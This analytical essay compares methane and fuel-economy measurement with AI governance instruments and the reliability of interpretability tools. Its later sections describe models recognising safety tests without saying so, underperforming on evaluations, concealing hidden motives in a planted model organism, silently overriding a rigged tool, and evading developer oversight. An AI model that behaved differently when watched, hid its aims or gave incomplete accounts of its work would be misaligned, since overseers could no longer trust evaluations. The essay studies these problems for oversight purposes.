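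The story is right about detection. The UN Environment Programme runs a Methane Alert and Response System that combines data from more than 30 satellite instruments. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), a UN press release, AI models pick out likely plumes, and human analysts check each one before the programme notifies a government or company. The models found 80 to 85% of the confirmed plumes before an expert had looked at the data.

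The response to alerts is much less impressive. UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen* gives a response rate of 1% for the system's first 1,200 or so alerts. The International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* reports that the rate rose to around 12% in 2025. UNEP counts a reply with information about the plume as a response, so the 12% includes cases in which nobody repaired anything. Bloomberg Government's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025) reports that the UN had sent more than 3,500 alerts to 33 countries by October 2025. By July 2026 the system had contributed to just over 40 actions to stop or reduce emissions. One repair can settle many alerts about the same site, so these two figures do not give a repair rate, but most alerts have clearly not led to a quick repair.

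The actions that did follow were valuable, since UNRIC reports that the sources involved had emitted an estimated 1.2 million tonnes of methane. Martin Krause, a UNEP director, said that "the challenge is no longer finding emissions but acting on them". The IEA proposes five steps for responding to an alert: a government official takes charge of it, notifies the likely operator, gets the operator to find and fix the source, verifies the result and records it. Even for the most urgent leaks, the IEA allows 30 days and calls that timetable ambitious. It also advises governments to give officials clear legal authority to make operators respond.

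Steinhardt's description of the European law is inaccurate. The European Union's 2024 methane regulation requires importers to show that producers monitor and report their emissions in a way equivalent to the EU's own rules. Independent assessors must verify the producer's reports, or the producer's country must have an equivalent system. Producers may mount their sensors on satellites, vehicles, drones, aircraft or boats. The regulation uses satellites mainly for a separate public monitoring tool and an alert mechanism, through which the European Commission notifies a country of a large leak and asks what it is doing about it.

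The import rules now face a delay that has little to do with detection. Under a deal of 19 November 2026, importers' monitoring duties would start in January 2029 instead of January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026). Importers had warned that they might not find enough compliant fuel while conflict in the Middle East was pushing up prices. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the delay by 341 votes to 224 a week after the deal, leaving only the governments' formal endorsement. CEPS's *The Methane Regulation has been postponed*, a commentary from a Brussels think tank, describes strong opposition from industry and producer countries and says the Commission "bowed to pressure".

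The Commission has to review by January 2028 whether there are enough independent verifiers to check the emissions reports. This detail supports Steinhardt, because a shortage of verifiers would be a bottleneck in measurement even though the satellites work well.

### Fuel economy: how a test made a law enforceable

Steinhardt writes that the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that imitates the resistance of the road, made fuel-economy standards possible in the United States by letting regulators measure fuel use repeatably. The law could hardly have worked without a repeatable test, because drivers, traffic and weather all change how much fuel a car uses.

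The procedure has several steps, which different organisations carry out. Technicians strap a car to the rollers in a temperature-controlled laboratory, and a trained driver follows a speed pattern on a screen, according to the car-buying guide Edmunds. The driver completes one pattern for city driving and another for the highway. In the combined result, the city pattern counts for 55% and the highway pattern for 45%, as DieselNet's *USA*, a guide to American vehicle rules, explains. Because the aim is to average the fuel used per mile, the formula is

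combined miles per gallon = 1 / (0.55 / city + 0.45 / highway)

A car that manages 20 miles per gallon in the city test and 30 in the highway test scores about 23.5. The Environmental Protection Agency sorts each manufacturer's products into representative groups rather than testing every version of every car, and uses the results to calculate an average for the whole fleet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then compares that average with the standard and enforces the law.

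Many of these choices are conventions, including the assumption that 55% of driving happens in cities and the way cars are grouped. ACEEE (2016), an American group that promotes energy efficiency, reports that real-world fuel economy is about 20% lower on average than the laboratory figure. A fleet that met the 49 miles per gallon then projected for 2025 would have averaged about 39 on the road. The law can still work with such a test because every manufacturer's cars go through the same procedure and regulators know roughly how large the error is.

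This should encourage anyone who wants to regulate with interpretability tools, because it means an imperfect instrument can be good enough if its errors are known and similar for everyone. But that condition is harder to meet with a probe than with a dynamometer. The same dynamometer can test any ordinary car, whereas testers generally have to train a new probe for each AI model, and its errors may differ from one model to the next.

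Cars also show the risk of relying on outward behaviour alone. The dynamometer test for emissions is a black-box test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Investigators could discover this by driving the cars on real roads and examining the software. A repeatable test had made the emissions law enforceable, but its predictability had also let the company design software to cheat it. Someone who worries that AI models recognise safety tests would likewise want evidence beyond outward behaviour.

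### Whether low cost turns a practice into a norm

Steinhardt's other mechanism is cost. Wind and solar power became much cheaper as production grew, until companies had a commercial reason to choose them. He hopes the same will happen with AI evaluation, which is still slow and expensive. The evaluation organisation METR often spends months of staff time on a single set of tests. If thorough evaluation became cheap, developers would use it to check their own products, customers would expect it, and concerns about legal liability would encourage the remaining developers to adopt it.

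Methane is a difficult case for this part of the theory. A company that captures leaking gas can sell it, so preventing a leak may pay for itself. The European Commission estimates that 30% of the available reductions would have no net cost and that the vast majority would cost very little. Yet low cost has not been enough to make good practice normal in the industry. In 2023, the world lost more than 196 billion cubic metres of natural gas through flaring, venting and leaks, enough to cover two-thirds of the EU's annual consumption.

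Another of Steinhardt's examples, pasteurised milk, shows how cost and law can work together. Subsidised milk depots first showed that there was a market, and commercial investment then made pasteurisation cheaper. Mandatory standards followed, and the lower cost made them easier to introduce.

Solar power differs from both cases because its main benefit, cheaper electricity, goes directly to the buyer. An AI company that evaluates its model may also benefit, for instance by finding a fault before its customers do. But if it finds signs of a hidden objective, it may have to delay a profitable release, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Cheap tests would probably spread quickly where they help a company sell a better product, as Rakuten's detector of personal data does. That is no reason to expect the same of tests whose most important results are bad news for the company that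 pays for them.

### Whether measurement creates political will

The US Department of Transportation's *Automotive Fuel Economy Program* records that Congress set the first fuel economy standards in 1975 in response to dramatic increases in petroleum prices. Engineers were comparing dynamometer results with track results at about the same time, and a technical report on this comparison dates from that October. The dynamometer made it practical to carry out a policy that legislators wanted for other reasons.

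It also did not settle how strict the policy should be. The law required the agency to set standards at the "maximum feasible" level after considering technology, economic practicability, other vehicle rules and the country's need to save energy, according to the National Academies' *Cost, Effectiveness, and Deployment of Fuel Economy Technologies for Light-Duty Vehicles* (2015). Even with better rollers, people have to weigh those factors against each other.

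Measurement plays a somewhat larger role in the methane case. Before satellites, governments could not respond to leaks they did not know about, and the rise in responses from 1% to 12% suggests that alerts and publicity put some pressure on operators. The IEA notes that UNEP publishes whether anyone answered an alert and whether action followed. But 12% is far below the 80% response rate the UN Secretary-General wants from countries, and the EU's delay shows that even a legislature that has passed a law can become less willing to act when energy prices rise. Measurement seems to increase political will a little and to make existing will much more effective.

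Political will can also produce measurement. The European Union's methane regulation created a duty for companies before a test method was finished. It requires the Commission to ask standards bodies to write harmonised standards for measuring emissions, and companies have to follow state-of-the-art industry practice until those exist. If the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or produce something inadequate, the Commission can write binding technical requirements itself.

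That weakens the argument that a law cannot require interpretability evidence until the tests exist. But the comparison is limited because everyone already agreed on what a tonne of methane was, and only the sensors, sampling methods and detection limits had to be chosen. A committee that wants to measure deception in a language model can settle similar choices by agreement, but not whether the reading corresponds to deception, which is a scientific question.

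Steinhardt's view therefore overlaps with the sceptics' more than it first seems to. A written procedure may be enough to make a tool useful to regulators if its readings are valid and people merely use it inconsistently. But if nobody knows whether the readings are valid, saying that the measurement is missing largely means that the tool is not ready.

### Where the three views part

The three views make different predictions about matters of fact, although few of their supporters have stated them as predictions.

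| Question | If governance has fallen behind | If the tools are not ready | If the measurement is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do laws and standards ask for evidence from inside models? | No, even where a tool could supply it | No, or only as an option, because drafters had good reason to doubt the tools | They ask for sound testing in general terms but do not name a test |
| Do the tools stay accurate on unfamiliar models and on problems that nobody planted? | Often enough to improve some decisions | No, and simpler methods do about as well | Results vary with each team's procedure and agree better once teams share one |
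| What happens after researchers show that a tool works? | Institutions still take years to use it | Institutions take it up fairly soon | Little happens until someone writes a cheap, repeatable test, and then use spreads |
| What would outsiders gain from access to a model's internals? | Evidence of problems that documents and behavioural tests miss | Little that they could not learn from behaviour | Findings that nobody can compare, until outsiders use the same tests |

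The wording of the rules alone can't settle which of the first two views is right, because under either view the rules would contain little about internal evidence. It would help to know whether drafters considered such evidence and rejected it, or left room for better methods later. The accuracy of the tools is a more direct test. Sceptics will have difficulty defending a rule that ignores a probe whose error rate stays low on models and problems its makers never saw. If the error rate rises in those cases, governance isn't lagging behind that probe, even if institutions are slow.

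Satellites already measure methane reliably, the UN sends alerts free of charge, and many repairs cost little, yet about seven in eight alerts went unanswered in 2025. This fits the view that slow institutions are to blame better than Steinhardt's theory. Fuel economy fits his theory better, but in that case Congress had already decided to act.

The answers may also differ from tool to tool. A detector of personal data could be ready for a technical specification now, while a detector of hidden objectives still needs years of research. It could then be fair to criticize institutions for neglecting the first detector but not the second.

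## Whether laws and standards ask for evidence from inside models

None of the main laws, codes and standards on AI requires a company to examine a model's activations, though some allow for it much more than others. The words "interpret" and "explain" in these documents are a poor guide to which ones do, because legislators and standards bodies often use them to mean something other than interpretability research.

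### The EU's duties on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them because the supporting standards were late.

Article 13 requires the company that builds a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, the deployer, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The company does this mainly through written instructions, which must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it could cause harm. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. On a plain reading, "where applicable"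 exempts a company from this last requirement if its system has no such ability.

Article 14 requires that the people who supervise the system be able to notice when it malfunctions, avoid trusting it too readily, override it and stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". That phrase is the closest the high-risk rules come to interpretability tools, but it refers to individual outputs. For a system that reads X-rays, a picture marking the areas that most influenced the diagnosis would fit. A probe that warns the doctor when the model's activations resemble those from cases it got wrong might also fit, but the article doesn't require one.

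Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a bank refuses someone a loan based on a high-risk system's score, the applicant can ask the bank for this explanation. The bank might reply that the system scored the applicant below the cut-off, largely because of two missed payments, and that an employee then confirmed the refusal. It could write this without examining the model's activations. It may have no choice, because the duty to explain falls on the deployer, which has often bought the system and cannot inspect the weights.

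Some biometric systems need a certificate from an independent body. An annex to the Act allows that body to examine the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

### Whether post-hoc explanations satisfy these duties

Companies that want to explain individual outputs usually use post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues concluded in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023) that the Act neither requires such methods nor bans opaque models, and relies instead on documentation and human oversight. They wrote before legislators settled the final text, including the right in Article 86, but their reading still fits Articles 13 and 14.

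Bordt, Finck and colleagues are more critical in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They consider cases where the company giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests, as a lender and a rejected borrower do. They mainly object that a complex model usually has many possible explanations, so the company can choose a convenient one.

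This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a model refuses a loan only when income is low and debt is high, and an applicant has both. One method removes each factor in turn. Removing either one reverses the refusal, so both get full blame. SHAP averages over every order in which the factors could be added and assigns half the blame to each. A third method adds the factors in one fixed order and assigns all the blame to the last one. A lender that would rather talk about debt than income can put debt last. All three methods describe the same model, and an applicant who is given one answer has no way of knowing that the other two exist.

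In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an older right to explanation under data protection law. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

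The ruling does not decide what Article 86 requires, but it suggests how a court might approach it. Explaining how different data would have changed the result needs only black-box access, because anyone who can query the model can work this out. A circuit diagram would probably fail for the same reason as the formula, since most customers could not understand it. Interpretability could still help check whether an explanation reflects the principles actually applied, as the court insists it must. If a bank blames missed payments, an auditor with access to the model could intervene on its internal representation of missed payments and see whether the score changes.

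These three articles give little support to the claim that governance has neglected interpretability, because they mostly concern what a recruiter, doctor or borrower needs to know about a particular output.

### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act, which is more relevant to the dispute, covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, which Steinhardt says do not yet exist. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. This is the only evaluation method named in the article.

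The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains the detail. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary; Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined. Following the chapter is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules applied from August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

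The chapter has something to offer interpretability researchers, even though its 40 pages never use the word "interpretability". The word "explainability" appears once, where the chapter lists a lack of it among the conditions that may make a model riskier.

An appendix to the European Commission's chapter requires signatories to give the teams that evaluate their models access, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients (which measure how a small internal change would alter the output) and logits (the raw scores from which a model picks its next word). Another clause extends the same terms to independent outside evaluators, whom signatories must normally appoint. With such access, an evaluator could run a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Since the appendix names activations and gradients, the drafters must have considered evidence from inside models and decided to make it possible without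 making it compulsory.

The qualification "as appropriate" leaves the initial decision about access to the company, which may also weigh the security risks of opening up its model. But before releasing a model, the company must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that covers the risks, how the company has dealt with them, and what access both in-house and outside evaluators had. If the report shows that evaluators worked only from outputs, the Office can ask why.

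Elsewhere in the chapter, behaviour dominates. The drafters give eight examples of evaluation methods:

- question-and-answer sets
- task-based evaluations
- benchmarks
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing
- studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous
- "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw
- simulations
- stand-ins for tests that involve classified material

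None of the eight is an interpretability method, although researchers use model organisms to test whether interpretability tools can detect a planted flaw. The Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but it need not include samples of activations. Signatories must also let outside evaluators examine a model after its release. For this access, the chapter lists the model, its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards, but not its activations.

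The chapter's glossary defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, which testers can look for in outputs alone. But the glossary also includes a model that detects an evaluation and then underperforms. An evaluator who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model recognised the test or found it hard. Comparing its behaviour in obvious and disguised tests may give a clue, as may its written chain of thought, if it has one. Without such clues, applying even this definition requires evidence from inside the model.

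Signatories must minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. The suggested remedies include better prompts, more computing time, different tools and fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but the evaluator still learns from how the model behaves afterwards.

Another glossary entry recommends techniques that make a model more transparent, such as reasoning traces that are "representative of the model's 'inner workings'" and legible to evaluators. A written trace can differ from the computation behind the answer, so somebody has to check that it is representative, for example by changing the activations that are supposed to carry a reasoning step and seeing whether the answer changes too. The chapter does not describe such a check, but a company that relied on reasoning traces would have trouble defending them without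 a similar test.

The chapter also requires a Model Report to describe changes that affect how well safety measures work, such as a chain of thought becoming less legible to humans. Lindsey's observation that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without writing out its reasoning is close to that example. A signatory in this position would have to give the AI Office the relevant information, but would not have to use interpretability to make up for the lost legibility.

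### Two meanings of "interpretability"

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. "Interpretability" is one of its central terms, but NIST defines it as the "meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes", while most researchers use the word for the study of a model's internals.

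Suppose hospital software gives a patient a score of 0.8 for the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In NIST's sense, the score is interpretable if the nurse knows that 0.8 is high for this ward and that a doctor should see the patient within the hour. A card beside the screen might be enough to explain this. A researcher who wants to interpret the same model would ask which internal components combine the patient's temperature and heart rate, and whether altering them changes the score. The hospital could follow all of NIST's recommendations on interpretability without anyone knowing how the model computes the score.

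NIST's other term, "explainability", is closer to the research sense of interpretability, because it refers to "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". But the framework suggests managing a lack of explainability by describing how a system functions in terms suited to the user's role and knowledge. It does not give a method for checking that the description is correct.

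NIST went further in July 2024, in a supplement for generative AI. It suggests that organisations apply and document several methods for explaining and validating models. These include gradient-based attributions, which use gradients to estimate how much each part of the input mattered, and analysis of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or passages inside a model. The first generally requires access to the model's internals, and the second often does too. Although neither involves a probe, a sparse autoencoder or activation patching, this is still a direct suggestion from a government agency to collect evidence from inside models. The supplement sets no required error rate and no penalty for ignoring the suggestion.

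Counting mentions of "interpretability" is a misleading way to judge what NIST and the EU's Code say about evidence from inside models. NIST asks for no internal evidence where it uses the word, but suggests such evidence in a passage about explanation. The EU's Code never uses the word, but it provides for access to activations.

At least one official document uses the word "interpretability" as researchers do. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced models are poorly understood. It recommends an interpretability research programme led by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and gives as one reason that such models are hard to rely on in defence. The plan supports research but does not require developers to use the results.

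### Management systems and public promises

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard on managing AI. An organisation that wants a certificate must set a policy, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose measures to deal with them, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, including testing, technical documentation and event logs. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

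The certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not any particular model. A company could choose to monitor activations as one of its measures, and an auditor would then check that it had done so as planned. Another company could decide that customer complaints were enough warning of trouble and, if its risk assessment supported this, get the same certificate. The standard has no threshold for deception or any other model behaviour, so it is unlikely to have one for activations.

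California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, is legally binding, but it mostly requires companies to publish information. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will evade its oversight. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside assessors were involved. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

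A developer could comply with SB-53 without using any interpretability, or while using a great deal and describing it in one vague sentence. The law requires less disclosure about interpretability than the rule Amodei proposed in 2025.

Among other incidents, developers must report when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The duty begins when somebody discovers the deception, so a successful deception goes unreported, and the law does not require developers to use any particular method to detect it. Seth and Sankarapu are right that this is a weakness, though they read too much into what the law requires.

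### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

The newest American instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. It describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

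1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

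"Internal" here means inside the company, not inside the model. Interpretability tools still have an obvious use in the first layer, because companies must monitor alignment and a model's behaviour may not reveal whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. The accord does not specify how to monitor alignment.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies agreed to in December. By the end of 2026 they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim for the board committee to have met. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

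A company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the minimum standards for the controls under audit. The audit will depend on those standards, which the companies will write themselves. If a standard included activation monitoring with a stated error rate, the auditor would have a definite claim to check. If it only required "appropriate monitoring", the auditor could do little more than confirm that some monitoring took place. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and that the accord allows for its measures to become law eventually. A test the six companies adopt now could therefore have considerable influence later.

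The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require outside checks on the very largest AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that would grow with the developer's size. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks and report safety incidents. The very largest would also have to hire licensed verifiers to continually assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards.

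The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and write rules on the minimum content of the frameworks. Those rules would largely determine whether verifiers looked inside models or mainly read documents. The rules are some way off, since the bill is still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

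Even a law that required audits would not supply the methods for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI depend on methods "that do not yet exist". The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act could face the same problem. Congress can require a company to hire one, but the verifier still needs a test to run on the model's behaviour or activations.

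### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Evidence it names | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | 2024 | Binding for high-risk systems | Instructions, accuracy figures, means to interpret and override outputs | Allowed |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 2024 | Binding on deployers | Explanation to the person affected | Unmentioned |
| AI Act, Article 55 | 2024 | Binding for the largest general-purpose models | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing | Allowed |
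| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | July 2025 | Voluntary | Eight kinds of evaluation, none based on interpretability | Allowed, with access to activations "as appropriate" |
| NIST framework and generative AI supplement | January 2023 and July 2024 | Voluntary | Documentation, tests and explanations | Allowed, and suggested in the supplement |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Voluntary, with certification | Risk and impact assessments, tests, logs | Unmentioned |
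| SB-53 | Signed September 2025 | Binding in California | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Unmentioned |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Company controls, outside audit, board review | Unmentioned |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | None unless Congress passes it | Published framework, incident reports, licensed verifiers | Would depend on later rules |

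No entry in the last column is "Required", so critics are right that institutions do not demand evidence from inside models. But the EU's Code provides for the access that interpretability tools need, and NIST's supplement recommends some internal methods by name, which means they are wrong to suggest that nobody has made arrangements for such evidence.

SB-53 and the White House Accord are harder to defend. The companies they cover include some of the leaders in interpretability research, and the two measures could have required each company to disclose what evidence it had collected from inside its models and how that evidence affected its decision to release a model. The immaturity of the tools is a good reason not to make approval depend on them, but legislators can ask for disclosure without first deciding whether the tools are reliable, and a company with nothing useful to report could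 say so.

### Whether neutral rules let new tools in

Defenders of these texts can reply that the drafters left out particular methods on purpose. A rule that names a tool may outlive the tool's usefulness, and changing a law takes years. If the EU's Code had listed the best interpretability methods in July 2025, it would have missed natural language autoencoders, which appeared ten months later. It might also have obliged companies to keep using sparse autoencoders after researchers had found something better.

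The EU's Code supports this reply more than its critics usually allow, because a new method could become part of a company's obligations without anyone amending the Code. Suppose researchers develop a probe that reliably detects deliberate underperformance. Signatories have promised evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and the European Commission's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond the practices that developers already accept. A company therefore could not excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors do not use the probe either. If the probe materially undermined the company's case that its model was acceptably safe, the company would have to update its Model Report. The AI Office could also ask the company why it chose one state-of-the-art method over another.

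The drafters had the expertise to design such a mechanism. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups, and the vice-chairs included Anka Reuel and Marta Ziosi, who have each co-written research on the technical tools and standards that AI governance lacks. Their wording looks much more like a decision to wait for better methods than like ignorance of the existing ones.

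But the mechanism depends on somebody deciding that a new tool has reached the state of the art, and the chapter gives no procedure for that. The company makes the first judgement, and it has little reason to volunteer for a test that could delay a release. The drafters also named eight acceptable kinds of evaluation, and interpretability is not among them. Companies may use methods outside the list, but a cautious company will see in it what officials already expect. The Code would be more neutral in practice if the list included at least one method that uses activations, for cases where a company can show that the method is valid.

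The chapter's quality requirements would help with that condition. Evaluations must be accurate in the setting where the evaluator runs them, informative about the model's behaviour elsewhere, and reproducible. A probe that worked only on its developer's examples would fail the second requirement, as would a benchmark whose scores did not carry over to real use. The AI Office could therefore hold both kinds of evidence to the same standard.

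Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of this works. Companies send full Model Reports to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A signatory may already have changed its evaluations because of a new interpretability method, or the AI Office may have asked one to do so, without the public knowing.

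## Whether the tools are reliable enough to support decisions

Whether an interpretability tool is reliable enough depends on the decision it supports. An investigator looking for leads can tolerate many wrong ones if they are easy to check. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often the tool misses a problem. A court deciding whether a company is at fault needs a method whose error rate both sides can examine. Published results support using interpretability tools to find leads. They give limited help with release decisions and do not yet support legal findings about what a model intended.

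### What the training guarantees

Natural language autoencoders provide some of the best recent evidence on reliability, because Anthropic used them to examine a commercial model before release and published many of the details. The tool has a verbalizer, which describes an activation in text, and a reconstructor, which turns that text back into an activation. The reconstructor is trained by regression to reduce the squared distance between its output and the original activation. The verbalizer cannot be trained this way because words cannot be adjusted by small amounts. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes an explanation more likely if the reconstructor used it to recover the activation accurately.

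Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score each pair by

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Initial training on summaries lets a pair capture 30 or 40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises that to between 60 and 80%. The remaining 20 to 40% is missing from the text, and nobody knows how much of that matters for safety.

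The two halves could also raise their score by developing a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. The researchers ran the tool on ordinary text and had another model check the explanations' claims about it. A substantial share of the claims were false, and further training did not reduce it. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation cited a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true.

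Anyone can check such claims by reading the text. There is no equivalent record of what a model was computing, so the researchers could not measure how often the explanations were wrong about the computation.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Some of the audit's findings began with odd behaviour staff had already noticed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the answer well before the model started writing it, and in the Russian case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The team guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

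In another case, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a code tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. A separate method, which traces how sparse autoencoder features influence an answer, supported this account.

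Models sometimes write that they suspect a safety test. The finding with the widest consequences concerned how often Opus 4.6 registered a test without writing so. For each transcript, the researchers generated explanations at 50 random points in the model's response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 referred to a test. An AI grader judged the explanations and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 that they graded by hand.

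The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and under 1% on real Claude.ai conversations.

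Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the readings changed as expected. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the readings, and steering it away lowered them. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The tool is therefore probably detecting something related to whether the model has recognised a test.

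The percentages are much less certain than the direction. If an explanation wrongly referred to a test only 1% of the time, then with 50 explanations per transcript the rule would still flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of transcripts in which the model had not recognised a test. The low figures for real use show that the error rate is much smaller there. It could be higher on exam questions, where an explanation may mention a benchmark simply because the text looks like one. The method can also miss awareness. On an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model's own writing revealed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the readings to compare tests with each other, not to estimate how often a model recognises one.

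### A benchmark with a known answer

Researchers need a model whose flaw they already know to measure how well an auditor does with the tool. They used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that was trained on invented documents about 52 preferences supposedly common to reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of these preferences, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An AI auditor questioned the variant and succeeded if it identified the common cause of the odd behaviours.

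Auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder helped, but auditors who used it still failed at least 85% of the time.

The researchers also trained the tool on a layer that earlier work on the same flawed model had shown to contain a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that information. Versions trained on a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not their common cause. In another variant of the test, auditors who could search the first-stage training data often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no benefit.

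Every run examined the same flawed model, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor might falsely report hidden motives in an ordinary model. Anyone who relied on the auditor's reports would need to know that rate.

### What Anthropic now uses the tools for

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey writes in his December 2026 update that the team now focuses more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its aims include detecting, during both training and use, misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, and finding out why a model did something unwanted. The team has helped investigate recent incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real people and systems. Such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

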